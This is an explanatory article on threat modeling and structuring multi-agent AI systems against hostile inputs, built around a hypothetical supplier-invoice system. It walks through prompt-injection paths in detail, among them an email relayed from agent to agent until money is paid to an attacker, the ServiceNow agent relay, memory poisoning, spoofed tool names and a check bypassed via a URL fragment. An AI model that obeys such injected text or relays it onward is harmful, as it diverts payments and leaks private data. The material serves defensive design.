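# Structuring multi-agent AI systems by their exposure to adversarial inputs

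## Why the arrangement of agents matters when inputs may be hostile

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that divide up a piece of work. Some of them read material from outside the organisation, such as emails, web pages and files from strangers. Others hold private data or can take actions such as paying a bill. A hostile email at first reaches only the agent that reads the mail. Whether the damage stops there depends on what that agent is allowed to do and which other agents act on its reports. The arrangement of the agents is therefore a security decision, as are the choice of model and the wording of its instructions.

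### Agents, tools and orchestrators

A language model takes in and produces text in word fragments called tokens. Its context window is the text it can use at one time, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents and its own earlier output. An agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal and can use tools such as search, email or payment. At each step, the model writes either an answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

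The term has no settled definition, but the working definition in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, is similar. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, adds memory and outside data sources to the list of parts and notes that some systems create more agents without a human asking.

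A multi-agent system has two or more agents, each with its own context, whose outputs affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by this interaction rather than by the number of models, so five agents running on the same model can still form a multi-agent system. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the parts to others. Anthropic built its research product this way, with a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. It found that several agents suit work that splits into parallel strands, overflows a single context window or needs many complex tools. These are performance benefits, and an arrangement that improves performance may not improve security.

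A firm might automate its supplier invoices with five agents. A Mail Reader reads the suppliers' emails, and a Web Checker looks suppliers up online. A Ledger Agent reads and changes the supplier records, and a Payment Agent pays the suppliers. The Planner, which is the orchestrator, takes requests from staff and assigns work to the other four agents, which report back to it. All five exchange free text and share one notes file, the arrangement that takes the least work to build.

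### Instructions and data in one text

An adversarial input is content that someone wrote or altered to make a system misbehave. Prompt injection is an adversarial input whose text the model treats as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the system will read later, and needs no access to the system.

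*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other targets. An attacker can put instructions on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve them, or email them to a system that processes mail. Instructions that were invisible to the person viewing a web page still affected the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar.

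*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to applications combining the developer's instructions and third-party text in a single natural-language context, with no reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary between them. Developers use tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and the model is supposed to prioritise the text accordingly. But the model has only learnt what the tags mean, and nothing forces it to follow that order of priority.

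*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model might withstand an injection. It might recognise that a web page is tool output, and therefore data, or it might have memorised what known attacks look like, which helps little against a new one. How much a model confused roles predicted whether an injection succeeded. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation and gives a way to estimate how much of it a given model has, which is right to treat as a quantity that varies between models.

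Models do resist some injections, but they have no component designed to guarantee that they will resist. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent decoded a disguised payload, identified it as an attempt to extract data and declined to pass it on to other agents.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into an input such as the name field of a web form. If the program pastes the field's contents straight into its query, the database executes the fragment. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the query's structure in advance and passing the field's contents separately as a value, which the database engine cannot interpret as a command.

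In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues against expecting the remedy for SQL injection to work for language models. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the data becomes an instruction. The same thing happens in SQL injection, but a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a designer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C grants that injection can be made harder, for example by training models to prioritise instructions or by highlighting which text is data, but in his account these methods add a distinction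 that the underlying technology does not make.

He concludes only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. His claim is about guarantees, so a model that refuses 99 injections in 100 doesn't refute it, because the attacker can rephrase and try again. A model architecture that kept instructions and data apart the way a database engine does would refute it.

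David C's alternative is to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a phrase adapted from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). That paper tells a story, true except for inessential details, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to files in the system directory so that it could record statistics about its own use there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

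The compiler used its own permission to write to the billing file on behalf of a user who had no such permission. A confused deputy is a component that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds them inadequate. The compiler could check for the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the permission. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler drew authority from both the operators and the user, and had no way to specify whose authority a given write should use.

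His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and would write the debugging output using whatever capability the user supplied. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

Hardy could repair his compiler because a programmer can state whose authority lies behind each write. That is much harder with a language model, because its tool requests depend on the whole context window and nobody can reliably identify which sentence was responsible. The remedy therefore has to come from outside the model, by choosing what authority it has while it processes a stranger's text. David C repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges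 should drop to those of that party. The NCSC's later advice is similar. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the centre called for oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means confining a program to an environment from which it can reach little else.

### Exposure, privilege and criticality

The rule needs three separate facts about each agent, and talk of "risky" agents tends to run them together.

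An agent's exposure is whether, and by what route, attacker-written content can reach it. The Web Checker is highly exposed because anyone can publish a web page. An agent's privilege is the private data it can read and the actions it can take. The Payment Agent has the most dangerous privileges, though it never opens an email or a web page. Exposure and privilege vary independently, and the harm from an injection depends on their combination. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an injection that achieves little in a tightly confined agent with narrow permissions but could lead to data theft in an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords.

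Criticality is how much harm follows if a given agent or channel carries hostile content, however likely that is. An agent can be critical even if its own tools are harmless. The Planner cannot pay anyone or change a record, but the Ledger Agent and the Payment Agent do what it assigns, so a false instruction from the Planner harms the firm as much as one inside the Payment Agent itself. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that the impact of an attack depends on which agents it can reach and what authority is available through them.

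### From an email to a payment

In the firm's arrangement, an attacker can get from the agent with the exposure to the agent with the privilege in four steps.

1. Posing as an existing supplier, the attacker sends an email that announces a new bank account. Further text in it tells whatever agent is reading to report the change as confirmed. The Mail Reader treats this as an instruction.
2. The Mail Reader reports to the Planner that the supplier has confirmed new bank details. The report is in the Mail Reader's own words, with none of the attacker's phrasing left in it.
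3. The Planner takes the report as the result of work that it assigned, and tells the Ledger Agent to update the supplier's record.
4. When the next invoice falls due, the Planner gets the account number from the Ledger Agent and passes it to the Payment Agent, which sends the money to the attacker.

The Payment Agent never saw the email. Its log shows a payment to the account on file, requested by the Planner. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in published attacks and call it control-flow hijacking. Trusted agents relay outside content until it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each handoff can look valid on its own, so the violation becomes clear only to someone who traces the content's origin and the authority behind the action through the whole run.

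The attacker may not need the instruction in step 1. An email that states a new account number in the supplier's usual style is a forged record, which is false content that gives no instruction but misleads whoever relies on it. A model that resisted every prompt injection would still report the number, and the money would still go to the attacker unless something in the system checked the number against another source.

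Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni documented the relay in a commercial product, Now Assist, the agent feature of the business software company ServiceNow. Acting as a user with few rights, he wrote hostile text into a support ticket. An administrator's request then set a harmless agent, whose job was to read and categorise, to work on the ticket. That agent enlisted a more powerful one on the same team, which read a ticket the low-ranking user could not open and copied its contents into one he could. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents were running with the administrator's privileges instead of the ticket author's, the same problem as in Hardy's compiler.

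This was a researcher's demonstration, not a theft, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such behaviour. But ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and revised its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. By default, agents that a customer deployed to the same channel were grouped into the same team and could find one another. He recommended, among other things, putting them on separate teams, which requires no change to the models.

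### Same models, same tasks

Given that recommendation, a designer has to ask which arrangement of the agents, with the same models and tasks, limits the harm a captured agent can cause. A captured agent is one that now follows an attacker's text. If the NCSC's argument is right, a designer cannot safely assume that every injection will fail.

Dividing a task among agents does not by itself help, and it adds risk when the agents trust one another's messages, because any internal message can then carry hostile content. Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* that filters at the edge of a system never inspect these messages. They tested a six-agent pipeline on models from 2024, so their success rates are out of date, but a better model does not close this gap because it results from where the filters are placed. The Australian Signals Directorate also notes that if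 one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first.

The alternative is a single agent that reads the mail, keeps the records and makes the payments. A hostile email then enters the context window of an agent that can pay, and the four steps become one. Splitting the work between agents reduces this risk when the agent that reads strangers' text has no dangerous tools and can send back only a narrow result.

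Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a subagent that reads a customer's full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. This is meant to keep the main agent's context focused, but it also keeps most of the outside text from reaching that agent. This protection is only partial, because 50 tokens of free text can easily hold a bank account number and an instruction to pay.

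Yang and colleagues write that the same multi-agent architecture may raise or lower risk, depending on the models, protocols and roles. They also warn against blaming interaction between agents for every failure in a multi-agent system. The hostile email, for example, would have worked on a single agent too. Dividing the invoice firm's system into five agents creates places where something could stop the email's effects, such as between the Mail Reader and the Planner or between the Planner and the Payment Agent. But nothing at those places will stop them as long as all five agents exchange free text and write to the same notes file.

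## Building a threat model for a system of agents

A threat model is a written account of how someone could harm a system. It sets out what an attacker would want, where the attack would begin and what would have to happen in between. Engineers usually make one from the design, while it is still easy to move an agent or close a channel. For a system of agents, the designer draws the system, lists what needs protecting, lists who could attack and from where, writes out the paths from entry to harm, and ranks those paths.

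### Drawing the system

A system is usually drawn as a data flow diagram, which shows its processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) works from such a diagram of a small firm's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. The diagram has ten processes, seven stores, two outside parties and 27 flows. Most of these elements are flows, which are easy to leave incomplete.

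In the invoice system, the processes are the five agents and their tools. The outside parties are the suppliers, the open web, the staff and the bank. The stores are the mailbox, the supplier records, the logs and the notes file. Messages to and from the Planner use four channels, but these are not the only links between agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Australian AI Safety Institute released in August, defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared file system. By that definition, the notes file links all ten pairs of agents, so the Mail Reader can influence the Payment Agent without the Planner passing anything on.

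The drawing needs a list of assumptions beside it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) modelled the threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They listed three assumptions they would not examine, such as the soundness of standard cryptography, separately from eight requirements they would check for violations. The invoice firm might assume that the bank's software works, and require that money go only to an account the supplier holds.

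### What needs protecting

That requirement specifies both a party and a property, which makes it more useful than just listing "money". Yang and colleagues argue that a threat model is incomplete without both, and the seven kinds of failure they found across the literature can serve as a checklist for the remaining requirements. Hostile influence can spread beyond the agent it entered. Agents that should supply independent evidence can come to depend on one another or on a single source. An attacker can corrupt a group decision, redirect the system's goal, or get private information to someone with no right to it. Authority passed through several agents can end up being used for a purpose its owner never approved. An overloaded agent can deny service to the others.

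For the invoice firm, the diverted payment is a failure of authority. The supplier records also hold other suppliers' prices and bank details, which are worth stealing even if the attacker never diverts a payment. Independence is a less obvious asset. The Web Checker is valuable partly because it gives the firm a second source on what the Mail Reader reports. An attacker who sends the email and also runs the website it mentions can make the two agents agree, so the firm appears to have two independent sources when the attacker controls both.

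### Who could attack, and from where

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where they start. An external adversary controls content or a service outside the system, such as an email or a web page. A user-level adversary works through an interface they have permission to use, such as an employee who sends requests to the Planner. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the message router or a data store.

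Attackers in the same position can have different capabilities. For example, an external attacker who can only send email has fewer ways to influence the system than one who also owns a website the Web Checker consults. The designer therefore also notes what each attacker can alter and how long the influence lasts.

An outside attacker who captures the Mail Reader becomes a member adversary. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) counts an agent as malicious if an attacker has compromised it while it was running, for example by prompt injection. In the paper's threat model, such an agent knows the user's original task, the other agents' names and advertised skills, and any results it has received. It can send any message, ignore work or stall, but it cannot forge messages from other agents. In tests with gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B, a single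 malicious agent caused up to 100% of tasks to fail, raised token use by up to 7.7 times and extracted up to 94% of the relevant past tasks from other agents.

Those figures are worst cases from systems with no orchestrator, where each agent chose who received the work next, so they don't transfer to the invoice firm. The attacker model transfers better, but it understates the attacker's power on one point. Unless the notes file records who wrote each note, a captured Mail Reader can write one that appears to come from the Planner. Write access to a shared store also gives a captured Mail Reader part of the power of an infrastructure adversary.

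The Australian framework adds the matter of who runs the agents on the other side. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can impose whatever controls it likes. It trusts an agent because it knows where the agent came from.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and share infrastructure, as in a marketplace. Trust rests on the agreement or on whoever mediates it.
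- In open environments, no central authority binds the participants. The default is distrust, and each organisation contains and verifies every interaction.

An organisation can apply fewer controls by itself when it knows less about its counterparties. The invoice firm can change the message format between its own agents in an afternoon, but changing what a supplier's agent sends requires an agreement with the supplier. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), the Australian government's summary of the framework, advises organisations dealing with anonymous counterparties to assume that their agent might be attacked or manipulated and to limit what it can access internally.

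The firm runs all five of its agents, but Reid and colleagues caution against putting a system that deals with suppliers or customers in the singular tier on that basis. Once a supplier uses an agent to write its emails, the system includes an agent that the firm does not govern, even though nobody at the firm decided to add it. The tiers also measure common governance, not exposure. A system in which one organisation governs every agent can still read email all day from strangers whose messages the organisation does not control.

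### Entry points that are easy to miss

Designers can easily list the mailbox and the open web as entry points. They are more likely to overlook content already in the firm's own systems and text that nobody thinks of as content.

An agent's memory is one such place. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates this with a set of test systems. In one, a web-surfing agent can save the user's preferences. A hostile page contains a fake preference that any code on a website should go to the code-running agent without confirmation, and the surfing agent saves it. When the user later asks for a page about birds that contains code, the surfing agent hands the code over to be run. These are laboratory demonstrations, but the attack needs little more than a memory that the agent can write to after reading untrusted text. The invoice firm's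 notes file is such a memory, and five agents share it.

Files that an agent wrote earlier carry the same danger. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, the system's code-running agent creates a web page on an attacker's instructions, and the surfing agent then visits the page and follows the instructions it finds there.

Tickets and logs can contain hostile text even though they, too, look internal. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the hostile text was in a support ticket in the company's own software. A log can include the subject lines of rejected emails or the text of failed requests, so an agent investigating a mail fault may read text written by a stranger in what seems to be a machine-generated record.

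Tool names and descriptions can also carry an attack, because an agent reads them to choose among its tools, and whoever supplies a tool writes them. Aviv and colleagues note that models tend to give such descriptions a lot of weight as instructions. A name alone can be enough to divert requests. In one of their demonstrations, a merchant on a shared tool service registers a price-quoting tool under the same name as the genuine one, and some requests go to it. The tool returns correct quotes, so nothing looks wrong, but it also collects live transaction identifiers. The merchant uses these to make the payment-credential service act on its behalf.

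The last item on the list is other firms' agents. A supplier's agent may pick up a prompt injection from its own email and, without the supplier's knowledge, pass it on in a message that looks legitimate. The message comes from the supplier's real address, so it passes any check on the sender.

### Writing out the paths

Content from an entry point does harm only when something carries it to an asset. Yang and colleagues describe each attack by its starting position, the interfaces it crosses and the failure it ends in. They define six interfaces. Admission lets a person, an agent or data into the system. Message transfer moves information between agents. State propagation stores information where it affects a later step. Authority transfer and action covers delegation and the use of privileged tools. Collective commitment turns several agents' outputs into one decision. Detection and intervention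 covers the safety checks, which an attacker can also target.

The false bank account in the supplier's email comes from an external adversary. It passes through admission at the Mail Reader, message transfer at the Planner, state propagation at the Ledger Agent and authority at the Payment Agent, and results in a failure of authorisation. The relay in ServiceNow's product starts with a user-level adversary, passes through admission, message transfer and authority, and results in a breach of confidentiality.

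Writing out the whole path also exposes attacks that can't be seen in any single step. Yang and colleagues describe experiments in which fragments of a prompt were harmless alone but caused harm when combined. An attacker could target the invoice firm in the same way, with an email saying that payment details are now on the supplier's website and a website listing a new account number. A filter would not flag either one as an injection.

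For each path, the designer can then ask what would happen if one of the links were removed. Yang and colleagues use this test to find out whether a failure depends on interaction. The firm could pay a bill for goods that never arrived without any interaction between agents, so it needs to compare bills with purchase orders however it arranges them. Removing the notes file, however, would prevent an attack that relies on it.

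The published evidence only partly shows which paths matter. Of the 197 works in the review, 115 had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations. Yang and colleagues group the attacks into eight recurring paths and find little direct evidence for two of them: the gradual redirection of an agent's goals by its peers or by shared state, and attacks on shared resources. A designer who ranked paths by the number of papers about them would put both near the bottom, but a lack of research does not show that a path is low-risk.

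### The invoice system's threat model

The firm's threat model now fits in a table. It describes the system as first built, with free text between the agents and one notes file. The table ranks threats by the size of the harm, then by how little the attacker needs.

| Entry point | Attacker | Asset | Path | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier email | Outsider posing as a supplier | Money owed to that supplier | Mail Reader reports a new account → Planner → Ledger Agent changes the record → Payment Agent pays | 1 |
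| Email and a matching web page | Outsider who controls both | The independence of the second source | Mail Reader and Web Checker report the same false account → Planner takes this as confirmation → record change → payment | 2 |
| Shared notes file | Outsider who has captured the Mail Reader or Web Checker | Later payments to any supplier | Captured agent writes a false standing instruction → Payment Agent reads it during a later task → payment | 3 |
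| Email that gives a web address | Outsider | Other suppliers' prices and bank details | Mail Reader → Planner gets records from the Ledger Agent → Web Checker opens an address with the records written into it → attacker's server receives them | 4 |
| Staff request | Employee with no right to change bank details | Supplier records | Planner accepts the request → Ledger Agent changes the record with its own permissions | 5 |
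| Description of a company-lookup tool | The tool's supplier, or someone who has altered the tool | Accuracy of supplier checks | Description steers the Web Checker → Planner receives a false all-clear → payment | 6 |
| Very many or very large emails | Any outsider | Payment on time | Mail Reader and Planner use up their capacity → genuine invoices wait | 7 |

The email comes first because anyone can send one and a completed payment is hard to get back. The theft of records in the fourth row would be easy to miss when reviewing one agent at a time. The Mail Reader sees text from strangers but holds no records, the Ledger Agent holds the records but cannot reach the internet, and the Web Checker can reach the internet but has nothing to leak, but the Planner connects all three. A person can find such routes by eye in a system of five agents, but the designer of a larger system needs to calculate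 how far exposure spreads.

The order of the middle rows is a judgement, and someone else might swap the third and fourth. Aviv and colleagues tested how repeatable such judgements can be. They scored their 48 threats on a published severity scale, separately for each way of deploying the protocol, and eight reached the High band in at least one deployment. Eight independent raters then applied the same scoring rules to a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original band. The raters agreed well about severity, but this doesn't show that attackers will choose the threats in the High band. Attackers use whichever path is still open, so fixing the first row makes the others more likely, and the firm should rank them again afterwards. Ranking the channels to decide where to place checks is a separate task.

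### How well the published methods cover the threats

Several published methods for finding threats can help a designer look for rows missing from the table. Microsoft's STRIDE is the common starting point. The analyst considers six kinds of threat to each element of the diagram: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

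Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried a STRIDE-based method and two others on the email-and-PDF system. They compared the results with a list of ten leading risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. They found no prompt injection with the STRIDE-based method, but with each of the others they found it in all four model-assisted processes. With none of the three did they find excessive agency, which means giving a model more authority than is safe. This gap is more worrying for a designer arranging agents, since most of that work is deciding who holds which authority. The gap may be partly due to the test, because the researchers studied a single system and examined only the model-assisted processes and the flows directly into and out of them, which would hide a path that runs through several components.

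Aviv and colleagues made a more detailed comparison. They listed 48 threats using MAESTRO, a method designed for agents, and then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to generate threats in the STRIDE categories, once for each of five deployments. STRIDE-GPT's output fully matched 19 of the 48 threats, partly matched 13, and missed 16. It missed only one of the nine threats that involve spoofed authority, but four of the seven that involve accountability, such as missing evidence of who approved what. It added no threats to the researchers' list.

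This comparison favors MAESTRO, because the researchers used their own list of threats as the standard and ran an automated STRIDE tool only once per deployment. But two outside annotators reviewed the 16 threats the tool missed and, after settling one disagreement, accepted all of them as valid and distinct. So the tool did miss real threats, even if 32 out of 48 is not a fair score for STRIDE.

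Most of these threats fit into STRIDE's categories once somebody has thought of them. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) presents a tool for tracking threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It cites a taxonomy that places all 38 of its threats in STRIDE categories. But nothing in the categories would lead an analyst to consider text that changes a model's reasoning while all the software behaves correctly. To address this, *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents.

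MAESTRO comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. It divides a system into seven layers, which IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* lists as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and then between layers. This can reveal threats that a STRIDE pass can miss, such as a poisoned tool or a false entry in an agent directory. Because the Mail Reader and the Payment Agent occupy the same layers, the analyst still needs the diagram to trace the route from one to the other.

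OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's list of agent threats to multi-agent systems. It is not an independent check on MAESTRO, because *00 - Overview*, an unofficial reference work derived from the guide, names MAESTRO as the framework. If a firm uses both and gets the same answer, that agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

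MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, and it helps describe individual steps in an attack path. According to *MCPThreatHive*, ATLAS models concrete system actions such as file access and does not natively capture attacks on a model's reasoning. *ATAG* (2025) likewise describes ATLAS as mainly concerned with traditional machine-learning threats, and proposes attack graphs, which show how one successful step makes the next possible. Both papers introduce their own tools, which is an incentive to stress ATLAS's gaps. In the trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the method with the broadest coverage drew on ATLAS and an OWASP knowledge base, but it too missed excessive agency.

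*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) rated 16 frameworks against 193 threats. It ranked OWASP's agentic initiative first with 65.3%, but states that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category of threat. Both results can be true only if 65.3% is a share of the maximum score on the study's three-point scale, not a share of the threats. The threat list began as about 1,700 suggestions from generative AI, which one certified professional reviewed. The study is more useful for identifying the categories that frameworks cover worst, unpredictable behaviour and data leakage, than for ranking the frameworks.

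The invoice firm could sensibly start with a quick STRIDE pass over every element of the diagram, then use the OWASP list as a reminder of attacks on models. It would still need to write out the paths, because the most expensive failures in the table run through three or four agents.

### How a threat model goes wrong

Whether a record can be trusted depends on who could have influenced it, regardless of which system stores it. The most common shortcut ignores this and marks everything inside the firm as trusted. Suppose the designer trusts the supplier records because only the Ledger Agent can change them. The false account number then becomes trusted data as soon as the Ledger Agent saves it. When the invoice falls due, the payment seems to come from a reliable source, and the analysis leaves out the top row of the table.

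A check can contain the same mistake. Trail of Bits gave its web-surfing agent a second model to inspect input from the web for hostile text. The designers of such a check assume that hostile text arrives in web pages. In the demonstration, the instruction was in the web address instead, after the # sign, where a user might paste it in without looking, and the attack succeeded.

Valid signatures can also mislead a designer. In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants one camera for at most $50. An agent in the shopping system compares each proposed payment authorisation with the user's request and raises an alarm if they differ, but an update to its instructions now lets it accept differences that the circumstances seem to justify. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with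 no named payee. The agent raises no alarm, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid because the merchant manipulated the terms of the authorisation before it was signed, and the cryptography protected it only after signing.

Threat models also go out of date. Aviv and colleagues found that the same threat could be absent from one deployment, present in a second and worse in a third, even though all three used the same protocol. They treated a deployment as a new class if it added a trust boundary between roles, a shared store, a new place where tools run, or a path to a different set of roles. The invoice firm could use the same criteria to decide when to repeat the exercise, and adding a sixth agent with access to the notes file would meet them. But these criteria would not have caught the camera attack, which became possible when somebody reworded an agent's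 instructions. Rewording instructions that guard a boundary changes the system's design, so it is also a reason to repeat the exercise.

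## Tracing exposure and limiting what exposed agents may hold

Before deciding which agents may hold private data or the power to act, the designer has to find every agent that attacker-written content could reach. A tracing procedure finds these agents in a system of any size.

### The tracing procedure

The procedure works on the data flow diagram and takes one attacker at a time. For an outsider, who can write emails and web pages, it has four steps:

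1. Mark every agent that reads content the attacker can write.
2. Mark every agent that receives free text from a marked agent.
3. Mark every agent that reads a store to which a marked agent can write.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a whole pass adds no new mark.

The procedure always ends, because no step removes a mark and the number of agents is finite. It takes at most *n* passes for *n* agents, and the order in which the designer examines the links doesn't affect the result. An agent ends up marked exactly when a chain of links leads to it from the attacker's content.

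The table shows the result for the invoice system, first as built and then with the notes file deleted.

| Pass | Newly marked, with the notes file | Newly marked, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mail Reader (emails), Web Checker (web pages) | Mail Reader, Web Checker |
| 1 | Planner, Ledger Agent, Payment Agent (all read the notes file) | Planner (receives both agents' reports) |
| 2 | None | Ledger Agent, Payment Agent (both take free-text assignments from the Planner) |
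| 3 | | None |

Deleting only the notes file delays the spread of exposure by one pass, but all five agents still end up marked. Exposure to a dishonest employee starts at the Planner instead, and a trace from there also reaches the other four agents.

Step 2 marks the receiver even if the message contains none of the attacker's words. Programmers have long tracked untrusted input through ordinary software, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) argues that their methods don't transfer directly to agents. Agents routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read. Untrusted text can also steer a decision without appearing in the result, for example if an email's urgent tone leads the Planner to skip the web check. And an agent may reuse stored content in a later session, when nothing connects it to its origin. The tracing procedure handles these cases crudely, by assuming that an attacker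 may control anything a marked agent writes.

That assumption overstates the danger, since a model may ignore the hostile text, but the worst case does occur. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, attacked a pipeline made up of a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. When they poisoned the memory of the undefended pipeline, the attack reached execution in every trial, across 60 tasks and three random seeds. The rate may not hold beyond this one small pipeline, but the result shows that a designer can't treat a link as safe just because a model is at the end of it.

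The trace misses exposure through any link the diagram omits, and some links don't look like messages. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) considers how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a given file. One must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, an agent that can edit another agent's instructions or install a tool for it can influence that agent without sending it anything, so the diagram needs a link for each such power. It also needs links for people, because a clerk who copies an account number from the Mail Reader's summary into a request to the Planner carries the attacker's content to the Planner.

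### Principles for limiting privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles. They meant the principles as warnings, so a violation is a reason to examine the design more closely. Several apply directly to the marked agents.

Least privilege means that every program has only the privileges it needs to do its job. This limits the damage from a mistake or an attack and reduces the number of programs to examine when something goes wrong. The Ledger Agent violates this principle because it can read every supplier's record and change any field, even though a payment requires only one account number.

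The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program, because an agent chooses its steps while it works. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires, and they count messages between agents as actions. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. A designer can still set outer limits because processing an invoice, for example, never requires a list of other suppliers' prices.

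Complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object, which means it needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The Payment Agent lacks one because it receives the Planner's request with no information about the email behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The invoice firm does something similar when it treats an account number as verified because it is already in the supplier records.

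Separation of privilege works like a safe-deposit box with two keys. When different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open it. Two checks aren't separate if the same attacker's content can reach both, and the trace shows whether it can. The Mail Reader's and Web Checker's reports don't give the firm two separate keys for a change of bank details, because one outsider can influence both.

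The notes file violates the principle of least common mechanism, under which users should share as little as possible because anything shared could carry information between them. Amazon Web Services' security guidance, *Design principles*, also recommends partitioning memory, tools and channels along trust boundaries. It adds that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary", so the Planner does not count as a safeguard just because it stands between the email and the payment.

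### Biba's integrity rule

These principles limit what each program can do, but none of them directly restricts the direction in which information flows. Kenneth Biba supplied such a restriction in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. He gave every program and every file an integrity level, which for a file depends on how much damage its sabotage could do. His strict integrity policy has three rules:

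- A program may read a file only if the program's level ≤ the file's level.
- A program may modify a file only if the file's level ≤ the program's level.
- A program may call on another program only if the other program's level ≤ its own.

Suppose information passes from one file to another through a series of programs. The first rule requires each program to be at or below the integrity level of any file it reads, and the second requires each file to be at or below the level of any program that writes to it. The level can therefore never rise along the path, so nothing from a low-integrity file can end up in a high-integrity one. This holds however many programs are involved, which matters because the rules have to stop indirect sabotage, such as the supplier's email, as well as direct sabotage. MITRE compares direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison hidden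 in someone's food.

Biba also described looser policies, such as the ring policy, which prevents low-level programs from modifying high-level files but lets any program read anything. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, this policy assumes that programs can process their inputs correctly. A language model that may obey a sentence in an email doesn't meet that assumption, so the ring policy is a poor choice for agents.

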